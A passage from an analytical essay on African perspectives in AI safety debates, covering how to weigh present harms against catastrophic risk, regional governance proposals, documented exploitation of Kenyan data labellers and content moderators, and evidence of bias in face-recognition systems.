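The compatibility view is most convincing in the middle rows. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask, for instance, whether injustice from current algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and they worry that researchers neglect such questions because these fit neither label. Orembo would recognise the credit-scoring case as her own, and it could also interest someone worried about permanent losses to humanity. Developers have also moved the boundary in the first column since 2020, so a problem that belonged to advanced systems then may now belong to current ones.

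The two words also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument does not require it to come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about whether anyone can usefully work on the problem yet. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, doubts that anyone can, and has compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

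Bristow and colleagues go further and deny that there are two camps. People also disagree about open-source models, whether recent progress has really changed what AI can do, and whether technology companies profit from talk of extinction, and their answers don't divide them neatly into two groups. Orembo herself calls frontier dangers legitimate but puts deployment first, so she fits neither stereotype.

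Still, a better vocabulary only partly resolves the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone admit that working on the most extreme harms and working on the most certain ones are "somewhat in tension", and suspect that this tension explains much of the division in the field. They also observe that someone who believes the worst-off should come first will probably choose to work on social justice, whatever she thinks about the odds of catastrophe. A critic who reasons this way can fully understand the alternatives and still put present harms first.

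### How low the bar should be

Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives a reason to look beyond the top row. In *Big bang, low bar* he defends a simple rule of risk management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials scorned the warning, the engineers' own managers gave way, and seven people died. The agency's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, where everyone could die, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk similar to that of commercial flying, which has roughly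 one serious accident in ten million flights. Even that risk, applied to eight billion people, comes to 800 expected deaths.

Price infers that the burden of proof is heavier for someone who wants to set extinction aside, who has to be extraordinarily confident, than for someone who wants to monitor it, who needs only a modest case. He considers the objection that this would let anyone stop anything by describing a large enough disaster. He answers that we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities they give for AI are far from tiny.

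He also thinks that the same people should deal with both short-term and long-term risks. Good regulation needs to cover both, and early decisions about a technology can be hard to undo. He concedes that time and money are limited and that "choices need to be made", but expects a combined approach to waste less of both on narrow specialisation.

The rule is a good answer to the demand to stop talking about extinction altogether. It is a much weaker guide to spending, because a low bar determines whether a danger deserves consideration, not how much money it should get. A poor country has many dangers that clear a low bar, including epidemics, droughts and ageing dams, and it cannot fund a department for each. Price also relies on experts, whose high probabilities are still only claims, and this will not satisfy Gebru, who disputes that the people who raise this alarm are good judges of it.

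### One remedy, two uses

If some measures reduce both kinds of harm, a government can buy those first and postpone the argument. Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan that is largely of this kind:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, with particular protection for the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
3. Teach the public, from schoolchildren to officials, what AI can do and where it goes wrong.
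4. Build an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

Governments could build on existing laws. Segun and colleagues count data-protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries and cybercrime laws in 39. Governments have less to build on in AI safety itself. Of the 41 African countries that researchers assessed, only Kenya had all three of government rules, government action and work by independent groups.

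The forum may be the most useful of the five for both agendas. It would publish a yearly report on incidents and gaps in the law, and negotiate with technology companies for fair terms and better safeguards across the whole continent. This would partly supply the bargaining power that Abungu and colleagues leave vague, because companies might be less willing to offend fifty markets at once than to ignore a single small one.

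The early-warning system is a harder case. It would scan social media, messaging and radio in real time for incitement in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo, which could prevent violence around an election now and catch larger campaigns of manipulation later. But a government could also use it to watch for dissent, and Segun and colleagues write that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. Unless someone independent runs it, the system could worsen one of the dangers they identify.

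Critics worry more generally that plans like this leave unclear which work gets funded. Segun and colleagues define AI safety to include security, ethics, the economy, the environment, technical failure and extinction, so a donation to AI safety in that sense could go to injured workers or to a team that tests models for dangerous abilities. Jecker and colleagues would expect the more dramatic subject to get the money.

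This paper's risk map mostly neglects both ends of the debate. The part headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control" discusses drones, stolen weapons, mercenaries and terrorist propaganda, but never an AI system that escapes its makers' control. The part on labour discusses jobs lost to automation but leaves out the pay and injuries of the people who label data. The paper's definition covers both Mathenge's complaint and Hinton's, but the map deals mostly with the risks between them, which is probably why 25 people could agree on it.

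Abungu, one of the 25, had taken a firmer position eight months earlier. He and his co-authors wrote that concern about AI in general would "not suffice", and they wanted study groups devoted specifically to highly capable systems. If they are right, a broad agenda does not automatically cover catastrophic risk, which needs its own staff.

### A place at the table

The remaining argument is about who writes the rules. Wiaterek and colleagues say that members of international safety bodies share risk information with each other that they won't volunteer to outsiders. They want the Africa AI Council, which a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025, to appoint a temporary group of experts and then a permanent regional task force. They note that national plans can take two years or longer, and that AI is moving faster than that. They also say Africa is excluded from the network of safety institutes,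 which slightly overstates the case because Kenya is a member.

This is a practical argument, and a critic of the network can accept it. Someone who thinks the network has the wrong priorities would still want to know that a model fails in Zulu before her health ministry buys it. People can also take part without dropping other demands. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* asks for both a theme on structural inequality, including monopoly, and more evidence on how frontier systems perform in tests in the Global South.

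Critics respond that Africans who join the discussion late lend legitimacy to an agenda that others have set. In Geneva, a South African delegate could ask for rules that reflect conditions in developing countries, and the hosts could record that Africa had taken part, but the session did not address what safety means. Orembo therefore demands African institutions that produce their own evidence.

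Bristow and colleagues want to bring the camps together, but they also give the critics another argument. Talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, which helps it attract investors and recruits, and it can draw regulators' attention away from privacy, copyright and low pay. Well-meaning researchers may therefore help companies they would like to restrain. Bristow and colleagues report that some people reject the very idea of reconciling the camps, and they believe these people are a minority. Readers cannot check this because the paper withholds the references to protect individuals.

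Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* that the British and Canadian governments supported one author's contribution. The Global Center on AI Governance, where Segun works, lists Google, Meta, the Gates Foundation and Luminate alongside its projects. One of those projects is a report on "tech justice", so outside funders evidently do not pay only for work on catastrophe. The group of authors is also small, and five of them, including Abungu, helped write two or more of the papers by Segun, Wiaterek, Ireri and their colleagues. None of this shows that their arguments are wrong, but a government that consults only these authors has not consulted Africans more broadly.

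But staying away would not solve the problem of legitimacy. African delegates give an agenda legitimacy mainly when they sign whatever text they are offered. They can instead attend, disagree in public and refuse to endorse a text that leaves out deployment risk. South Africa's refusal to sign the G20's 2019 declaration on data attracted notice because the country was a member and could have signed.

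### A hundred staff-days

A hypothetical budget shows how far the two agendas can share resources. Suppose an African regulator has 100 staff-days a year for AI, about five months of one person's work.

It spends 20 days on incident reporting. People can use the same form to report a welfare payment that an algorithm wrongly stopped, a moderator's breakdown, or a chatbot that explained how to make a poison. It spends another 20 days on audits, for which it demands documents and logs from companies that sell or use AI. These tasks serve both aims, because an official with access to a company's files can check for bias and suppressed safety tests on the same visit.

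The other 60 days can go to labour inspection or to testing frontier models. Inspecting one data-work firm takes 6 days, including private interviews with workers. Setting up the testing takes 15 days, since staff have to learn the tools and translate the questions. Each model then takes another 15 days to test.

| | Incident reporting | Audits | Labour inspection | Frontier-model testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
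| All to labour | 20 days | 20 days | 60 days, 10 firms | None |
| Even split | 20 days | 20 days | 30 days, 5 firms | 30 days, 1 model |
| All to testing | 20 days | 20 days | None | 60 days, 3 models |

It is consistent to care about both agendas, but they can still compete for funds. Here the first model test uses money that would have paid for five inspections, so the workers in those five firms lose the benefit of an inspection, even if the regulator sincerely cares about them.

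The same dispute arises on a smaller scale within the shared tasks. Suppose running the reporting system takes 5 of its 20 days and investigating a report takes half a day. The staff can then investigate 30 reports. If 90 arrive, they need a rule for choosing which to investigate. Ranking reports by harm already done would put the stopped welfare payment first, while ranking them by the worst that could happen next time would put the poison report first. The scope of audits similarly depends on how parliament words the law. A right to examine "AI systems" may not extend to payslips and subcontracts, and adding those words would take no staff-days.

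The conflict over the remaining 60 days would be much smaller if regulators pooled their work. Ten of them could each give 6 days to a regional institute of the kind that Orembo, Segun and Wiaterek all want. That would be enough to test three models, and each regulator would give up one inspection. A regulator acting alone gives up five inspections to test one model. Pooling helps because a test result about a model in Kiswahili is useful in both Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, whereas an inspection in Nairobi reveals nothing about an office in Accra. Ireri and colleagues suggest reducing the work further through open tools, shared findings and tiered testing, in which the institute would run a quick check on every model and a full test only on those that look suspicious.

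Pooling saves less where countries use different models or languages, and the institute would depend on companies for early access to new systems, which they now grant voluntarily. Pooling also does little to address deployment risk, because somebody still has to find out what a particular welfare office does with the model's output.

One could object that an AI regulator would never face this choice, because labour inspection is the labour ministry's job. Bristow and colleagues recommend a similar division, with separate teams responsible for separate concerns. This would move the dispute from the regulator to the finance ministry, which has to fund both teams from the same taxes.

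If a foreign donor offers to fund 30 extra days of the regulator's work, but only for frontier testing, turning the offer down would not pay for any inspections. The offer would come at the expense of inspections only if the regulator moved its one trained officer to the new project, or if the donor would otherwise have funded labour rights. Whether concern about extinction diverts money in this way is an empirical question, which regulators could help answer by publishing how many days they spent on each task instead of a single total for "AI safety".

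## Evidence on exploitation in African data work

Data work is the paid labour of labelling, ranking, writing or moderating material for AI systems and online platforms. An AI developer or social-media company, usually an American one, hires an intermediary to provide this labour. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms such as Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi, and uses human managers to supervise its staff. A labour inspector who visits such a firm in Nairobi will meet the workers, but probably nobody from the client company. Other intermediaries, such as Outlier, a subsidiary of the American company Scale AI, are online platforms that recruit people over the internet and give them small tasks. Platforms generally pay for each task a worker completes accurately, so a worker without tasks earns nothing.

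Subcontracting makes it hard to say who is responsible for the worker. When a journalist asked OpenAI about pay on the ChatGPT project, the company said that was a matter for Sama. Workers often cannot contradict such answers in public because they have signed confidentiality agreements. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) gets around this secrecy by using access rights in European data-protection law to obtain moderators' employment contracts. It argues that confidentiality agreements can help client companies escape responsibility for how their subcontractors treat workers.

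Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, identified 17 intermediaries, ten of which currently operate in Africa, across 43 countries. Six of the 17 have their headquarters in Africa and five in North America, which complicates the thesis of data colonialism (that taking data for others' profit continues colonial extraction), although the clients are mostly American and European. The map is more reliable on the firms' locations than on their employee numbers. It lists more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore, which is implausible.

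### Labelling and moderation

A data labeller makes examples for a model to learn from, for instance by outlining pedestrians in a photograph or marking a paragraph as hate speech. A moderator decides whether a user's post on Facebook or TikTok may stay up. People often confuse the two jobs, partly because Sama did both in Nairobi and some workers have held both. Platforms also use moderators' decisions to train software that detects forbidden posts, so moderation contributes to AI development even when moderators weren't hired for that purpose.

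Still, evidence about one job may not apply to the other. The best medical evidence concerns people who moderated Facebook, and the best evidence on pay concerns people who labelled text for ChatGPT. Neither shows much about people who outline pedestrians in images all day, whose work may be badly paid but is unlikely to traumatise them.

### The ChatGPT contracts

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen Kenyans were split into three teams to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the project for *TIME* in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

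OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and the senior staff who checked their labels could take home up to $2. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. The juniors took home less than that, though the comparison is slightly unfair to Sama because minimum wages normally apply before tax.

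Sama disputed the numbers. A spokesperson said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The spokesperson added that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. These costs mean that the gap between $12.50 and $1.32 is not all profit. Sama also disputed the pace. Three workers said the company expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. A worker would have about two minutes per passage at 250 a shift and nearly eight at 70, and some passages ran to well over 1,000 words.

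All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that staff could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

Accounts from four anonymous volunteers out of about 36 workers cannot show how common such injuries were. The payslips and contracts are better evidence because they do not depend on who was willing to talk. But they cover only one small project at one firm, and Sama delivered its last batch of labels in March 2022, so they are weak evidence of current pay.

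The workers also lost out when the project ended. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI under a separate pilot, and a billing document classed some of the 1,400 images it delivered as child sexual abuse. Sama says OpenAI added illegal categories after work started. OpenAI says there was a miscommunication, that it never wanted such images and that it did not open them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Most of the text labellers moved to jobs without the explicit-content bonus of about $70 a month, and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such content, the workers replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

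### The moderators' diagnoses

In December 2024 a law firm filed medical reports on former Facebook moderators with Nairobi's labour court. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions. According to The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, 81 per cent of those he evaluated had severe or extremely severe PTSD, and at least 40 were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines. His affidavit, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, states that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating. He concluded that the work was the main cause.

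A psychiatrist's diagnosis is better evidence than a questionnaire, but Kanyanya examined people who were suing for damages, and his reports support their side. He also had no comparison group, such as call-centre workers who had lost their jobs at the same time. This matters because losing a job can itself make people ill.

Selection may matter less here than in most lawsuits. About 185 moderators joined the case, and Perrigo reports that some 200 people lost their jobs when Sama gave up its Facebook contract. If most of the petitioners held those jobs, they make up most of the workforce rather than an unusually harmed minority. Severe PTSD in 81 per cent of 140 people amounts to about 113 cases, which would be more than half of the workforce even if nobody else among the 200 had it.

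Some of the symptoms also suggest that the work itself caused the harm. Four moderators developed a fear of clusters of small holes after seeing holes in decomposing bodies on Facebook, and unemployment is unlikely to explain that. The reports are therefore strong evidence that moderation at this one site injured many people. They cannot show how common such injuries are among moderators at better-run sites, let alone among ordinary data labellers.

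Meta says that it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard in each market and to provide on-site support from trained practitioners, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has claimed that it offered its workers unlimited mental health support. Both companies describe what they required or promised, while the moderators complain that they could not get enough support.

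### Surveys that workers helped to write

Five members of the African Content Moderators Union, including Richard Mathenge, co-wrote the study by Pidoux and colleagues. Union members also helped design its questionnaire, which the union circulated through its network. Of the 81 people who responded, 78 had been moderators and three had worked only as labellers. Sama had employed 48 of the 68 who named an employer, and 62 of the 66 who gave a location were in Kenya.

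Of the 63 respondents who answered a question about problems at work, 56 reported low pay, 54 high emotional stress and 52 fear of reprisal for speaking up. Of 61 respondents, 27 had contracts for more than eight hours a day, but 38 of 62 said they had worked that long. Of 58 respondents, 47 earned $500 a month or less. Pidoux and colleagues give the number as 42, apparently because they left out the five people who earned under $100. They compare these earnings with the average of $590 a month in Kenya.

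Pidoux and colleagues call their survey exploratory and do not claim it is representative. But they also write that poor conditions are consistent across companies and countries. A survey of 81 people, nearly all in Kenya and most from Sama, cannot support that claim. It is much better evidence about Sama than about the 43 countries on the map.

Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to AI labelling in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*. In December 2025 they surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers, of whom 120 had labelled data and 67 had moderated content. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, about half the $540 they give as the national average. Sixty respondents saw graphic material every day. Workers who saw more of it were not paid noticeably more than others with similar hours and experience, so the bonus on the OpenAI project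 may have been unusual.

More than half of these respondents (79) said they had worked "directly" for a large technology company, and 51 of those named OpenAI. Some of the 51 may have worked for an outsourcing firm on OpenAI's behalf, so their answers are probably not evidence that all of them had employment contracts with OpenAI. In the union's survey, some people named both an outsourcing firm and Facebook as their employer, evidently because they worked for the firm on Facebook's behalf.

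The two surveys are not fully independent. Mophat Okinyi, who labelled data and checked its quality at Sama, co-wrote both, and both recruited through workers' organisations, so some people may have answered both. People with grievances are more likely to join such organisations. But anyone still employed has a reason to stay silent, and 83 per cent of the union's respondents were unemployed. The surveys show that a substantial group of Kenyan workers report low pay and distressing work, but not what share of the industry's workers they make up.

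### Hired to wait

Some platform workers complain instead that they have no work. *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* (2026) describes a year-long investigation that Arends and Cleary carried out for Africa Uncensored, with interviews in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya. They began with the hypothesis that platforms used their recruitment tests to get free training data. They report that eight months later they learned the tests for AI tutors were standardised, which disproved the hypothesis.

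Arends and Cleary found that many recruits waited months without a task while the platforms kept hiring. On 2 May 2025, Outlier was advertising more than 42,000 jobs on LinkedIn. Arends and Cleary call the practice "labor hedging": a platform keeps a large reserve of unpaid people to look big enough to win contracts and attract investors.

Arends and Cleary have better evidence for the idle reserve than for the motive. They cite a post in which another platform, Mindrift, explains that when a client asks for 50 cybersecurity experts, it has already found and vetted them. This shows that Mindrift hires ahead of demand, but not that it wants to impress investors, since any agency might do the same to serve clients quickly. They also do not say in their account how many workers they interviewed, or give figures for their claim that wages are below subsistence.

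Their finding does, however, show a weakness in the pay figures. A worker who is paid $10 for an hour of tasks after waiting three unpaid hours for them earns $2.50 an hour overall. A survey that records only the rate per task would miss the unpaid waiting.

### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of the industry argue that these jobs, however modest, pay more than young Kenyans could earn elsewhere. Sama has claimed to pay four times the local minimum wage. Four times the $1.52 hourly minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi would be about $6, well above the $3.74 an hour that Sama gave as the most anyone could earn on the OpenAI project. But the company may have been referring to a lower minimum or to different work.

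| | Workers | Pay | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo | Text labellers for OpenAI, 2021–22 | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax | Receptionist's minimum, $1.52 |
| Sama's reply | The same | $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax | Nothing |
| Pidoux and colleagues | Mostly former moderators | $500 a month or less for 47 of 58 | National average, $590 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Mostly labellers | Most often $200 to $300 a month | National average, $540 |

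None of these yardsticks is enough to rebut the defenders' argument, which depends on what the same people, with the same education, would earn if the data-work firms left. The national average leaves out people who earn nothing, and Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67 per cent among Kenyans aged 15 to 34. Many data workers may have no better offer, and the labellers who objected when Sama dropped OpenAI seem to have thought they had none.

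Defenders add that if Kenya makes the work more expensive, clients will take it to another country. This worry is serious because clients can leave quickly. The Associated Press reports that in April 2026 Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after Meta ended a contract. Nothing in the report suggests that Meta ended the contract because of wages or lawsuits, but the layoffs show how many jobs can depend on a single client.

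According to Pidoux and colleagues, the workers object to the conditions of the work, not to the work itself. A deal can leave someone better off and still exploit her if the stronger party uses her lack of alternatives to impose terms it could easily improve. The ChatGPT contracts suggest that OpenAI and Sama could have improved theirs. Ignoring tax, doubling the junior labellers' take-home pay would have added about $1.32, or 11 per cent, to an hourly bill of $12.50. At $12.50 an hour, the contracts' $200,000 would buy 16,000 hours of work, so the raise would have cost roughly $21,000 in total. By January 2023 OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion.

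Higher pay would not resolve every concern, because it would not stop workers' flashbacks. The argument that the work is better than the alternatives also assumes that people knew what they were accepting. Some of the Facebook moderators dispute this. The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* reports that moderators who came from other countries want the court to declare that their recruitment by Meta and Sama amounted to trafficking for forced labour. If the court agrees, the fact that the job paid more than their previous one will matter little.

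### Courts, parliament and unions

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He says Sama sacked him for trying to form a union. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, and the group later grew to about 185. They allege that Majorel, which took over the moderation work, refused to consider them for jobs. Settlement talks failed in October 2023.

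Meta argued that it did not employ the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases could go ahead. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports that the court also refused to suspend the moderators' dismissals and keep them on salary while the cases continued.

More than two years later, no court has decided whether their allegations are true. In February 2026 the labour court postponed rulings the petitioners had awaited, and one of them told reporters that the delay had worsened the psychological harm (allAfrica, *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners*, 2026). Two months later, the court issued a procedural order requiring a Meta director to appear for cross-examination about her affidavit, which allAfrica reported under the headline *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook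 Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*. The case came before the court again on 19 October, and Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) still treats the claims as unproven. Thirty other former moderators have filed a new suit for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

Press reports differ on how much the larger group is seeking. Associated Press gives $1.6 billion, while News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* gives 25.9 billion shillings, or about $210 million at the exchange rate Perrigo used. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it equals 185 times the 140 million shillings that The Citizen reports each migrant moderator is seeking. Meta also faces a non-labour case in Nairobi, in which the petitioners allege that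 Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war (Gathimba 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

Kenya's government published the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill in November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling. In December President William Ruto announced that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles, and he promised that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter". Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) points out that the bill was still before parliament at the time. Business groups wanted responsibility for outsourced workers to rest largely with the outsourcing firm, while tech workers wanted it to extend to companies that control or benefit from their work. The National Assembly passed the amendments on 19 August 2026, and in late September they were awaiting Ruto's signature.

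The bill would also benefit workers. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader, argues in allAfrica's *Kenya: Parliament Proposes Law to Recognise Remote Workers* (2026) that the old Employment Act was written for physical workplaces, and that the new definitions will recognise remote outsourced workers as employees. Radio Generation's *National Assembly invites public views on Business Laws Amendment Bill* adds that safety law would count the places where they work as workplaces. But Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026) interprets the bill as making a firm such as Sama answer workers' claims even where another company benefits from the work, which in effect frees clients such as Meta. If so, the bill would do the opposite of what Ruto promised Sama, because workers would have a clearer claim against the contractor and a weaker one against the company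 with the most money. The pending suits concern earlier events, and new laws do not usually apply to the past, so the bill may matter more to future workers than to Motaung.

Workers have objected through several associations. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers asked the government to amend three clauses they said favoured foreign investors. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a human-rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter outsourcing rules (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*). The African Content Moderators Union has published research and supported legal action, but the five members who helped write the survey have all left the firms they criticise, and claim that retaliation played a part. A union whose leaders no longer work in the industry can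 hardly threaten to strike, so it depends heavily on courts and journalists. It has had some success with journalists; the Columbia Journalism Review credits Perrigo's earlier story about Sama's Facebook moderators with leading to a lawsuit and to the workers' vote to unionise.

### Harm done for the sake of safety

OpenAI hired the ChatGPT labellers to make its product safer. GPT-3, an earlier model, had learned from vast amounts of internet text and tended to produce violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second system to recognise such text and block it before it reached the user. To train that system, people had to read and label examples. An OpenAI spokesperson called this classification "a necessary step" in reducing harmful content.

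This labelling work was AI safety in the broad sense, because it addressed abusive chatbot output rather than a threat to human survival. But developers also use human raters to teach more capable systems how to behave, so work on keeping such systems under control can depend on the same kind of labour. Orembo's distinction between model risk and deployment risk leaves out the harm to the labellers, because that harm came from making the system.

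The critics cannot simply ask OpenAI to do less safety work, because without the filter more people might have read what the labellers read. Someone had to read the passages, but the filter's purpose does not excuse having labellers read 250 of them in a shift for $1.32 an hour. A company that wanted both a safe chatbot and healthy labellers could have limited exposure, checked that the counselling took place and paid a little more.

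None of this evidence depends on a view about extinction, and it does not show that talk of extinction causes anyone to neglect data workers. Arends and Cleary come closest to making that connection when they argue that talk of superintelligence disguises exploitation as innovation. However, they quote Sam Altman on shared prosperity and cite Elon Musk's prediction of human-level AI by 2026. These are promises rather than warnings, so they do not show that warnings about extinction obscure data workers.

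The dates also make it hard to blame the moderators' treatment directly on warnings of extinction. OpenAI's project with Sama was over, and Motaung had already sued, a year before the extinction statement appeared. Since then, Meta has hindered the moderators because it did not want to pay damages, and Kenya's government has done so because, by Gathimba's account, it was eager for outsourcing jobs. Warnings of extinction may still have done harm indirectly, by occupying legislators in Washington or Brussels who would otherwise have held American companies accountable for their contractors. To establish that, a critic would have to find legislators who were ready to act on data work but turned to extinction instead.

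## Evidence on biased systems and data extraction

Besides their arguments about data work, the critics claim that AI systems work worse for Africans than for other people and that foreign organisations take African data on unfair terms. These two claims can be in tension, because developers usually reduce bias by collecting more data about the people they have neglected, and critics of extraction object to much of that collection.

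### How unequal error arises

Developers train a machine-learning system to make as few mistakes as possible over all its examples. If a group supplies few of the examples, the system can be wrong about that group often and still score well. The developers may never notice, because their test examples tend to have the same gap. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) checked two standard sets of test photographs. Women with darker skin made up only 4.4 per cent of the 500 people in one set, which the American government had issued as geographically diverse, and 7.4 per cent of the people in the other.

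Even a system free of such errors can carry what Orembo calls deployment risk. In The Elephant, Birhane gives a medical example that involves no AI. Mammogram screening has worked in rich countries, but researchers found that it does little to reduce breast cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Examination by hand works better for them. Birhane also points to Kenya's national biometric ID. Enrolment required papers such as a birth certificate, which members of some ethnic and religious minorities have long had trouble getting. They would still be left out even if the scanner never misread a fingerprint, however much data it was trained on.

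### Gender Shades

Because the standard photo sets were unbalanced, Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many women sit in their parliaments. Just over half of the members (661) were African. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the upper three grades as darker. In April and May 2017 they had products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ label every face as male or female. The table gives the error rates.

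| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

IBM's product was wrong 12.1 per cent of the time across the whole set. If its error rate for each group had stayed the same, it would have been wrong only about 5 per cent of the time on the government's set of 500 people, because so few of them were darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only the 5 per cent figure would have had no reason to worry.

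Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately because the African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. The South African pictures were good, and the country's members of parliament varied most in skin colour. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women there and nobody else. The lighter women's perfect score could owe something to luck, since there were only about 27 of them, but luck cannot explain roughly 37 mistakes among about 154 darker women.

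The two researchers do not claim that skin colour alone was responsible. Facial shape and conventions for displaying gender may vary with skin colour, and the companies may have trained their products on too few examples of either. Face++ also did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. The results are therefore stronger evidence about darker-skinned women than about Africans in general.

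The 2017 error rates are also out of date. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year and found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates on darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Together, the two tests show that large companies sold products without checking whether they worked for everyone, and that public embarrassment could make them do better. But the 2017 rates don't show how well a camera in Kampala works now.

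### From a wrong label to a wrongful arrest

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether software could tell men from women. They left the task police need, identifying individuals, to later research. But they cite a 2012 finding that face-recognition systems used by American law enforcement were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30.

Errors in a test do not themselves hurt anyone, but misidentification can when police act on it. American police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after a system mistook him for someone else. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* announces an award to him for speaking about it. His case cannot show how often such harm happens. Estimating that from test results requires knowing how many people the system scans and what officers do when it reports a match.

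Suppose that cameras in a city compare 50,000 faces a day with a list of wanted people, 20 of whom walk past. The system recognises 18 of the 20 and wrongly matches one in every thousand other people. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99.9 per cent accurate, but of the roughly 68 alerts it sends the police each day, about 50, or nearly three-quarters, will be about innocent people. If the system misidentifies women five times as often as men, and equal numbers of each pass by, five out of six of those innocent people will be women. Whether any of the 50 innocent people is detained depends on whether an officer checks the match before acting on it.

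### What is known about systems in African use

Error rates for police cameras in Africa are mostly missing from the public debate. Birhane questions the accuracy of the face recognition introduced in Harare, Kampala and Johannesburg because, she argues, developers trained it on unrepresentative faces. That is a reasonable inference from how such systems fail elsewhere, but it is not a measurement of accuracy in these cities. The Ugandan police's claim of more than 836 arrests leaves out how many of those people the cameras had misidentified.

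Surveillance may be a bigger issue than accuracy. Segun and colleagues report that activists in the Zimbabwean city of Bulawayo, like those in Uganda, mainly fear being watched. A camera that recognised every African face perfectly would be fairer to innocent people, but it would also be more useful to a government that wanted to follow its opponents. Critics of bias and critics of surveillance may therefore want opposite things from engineers.

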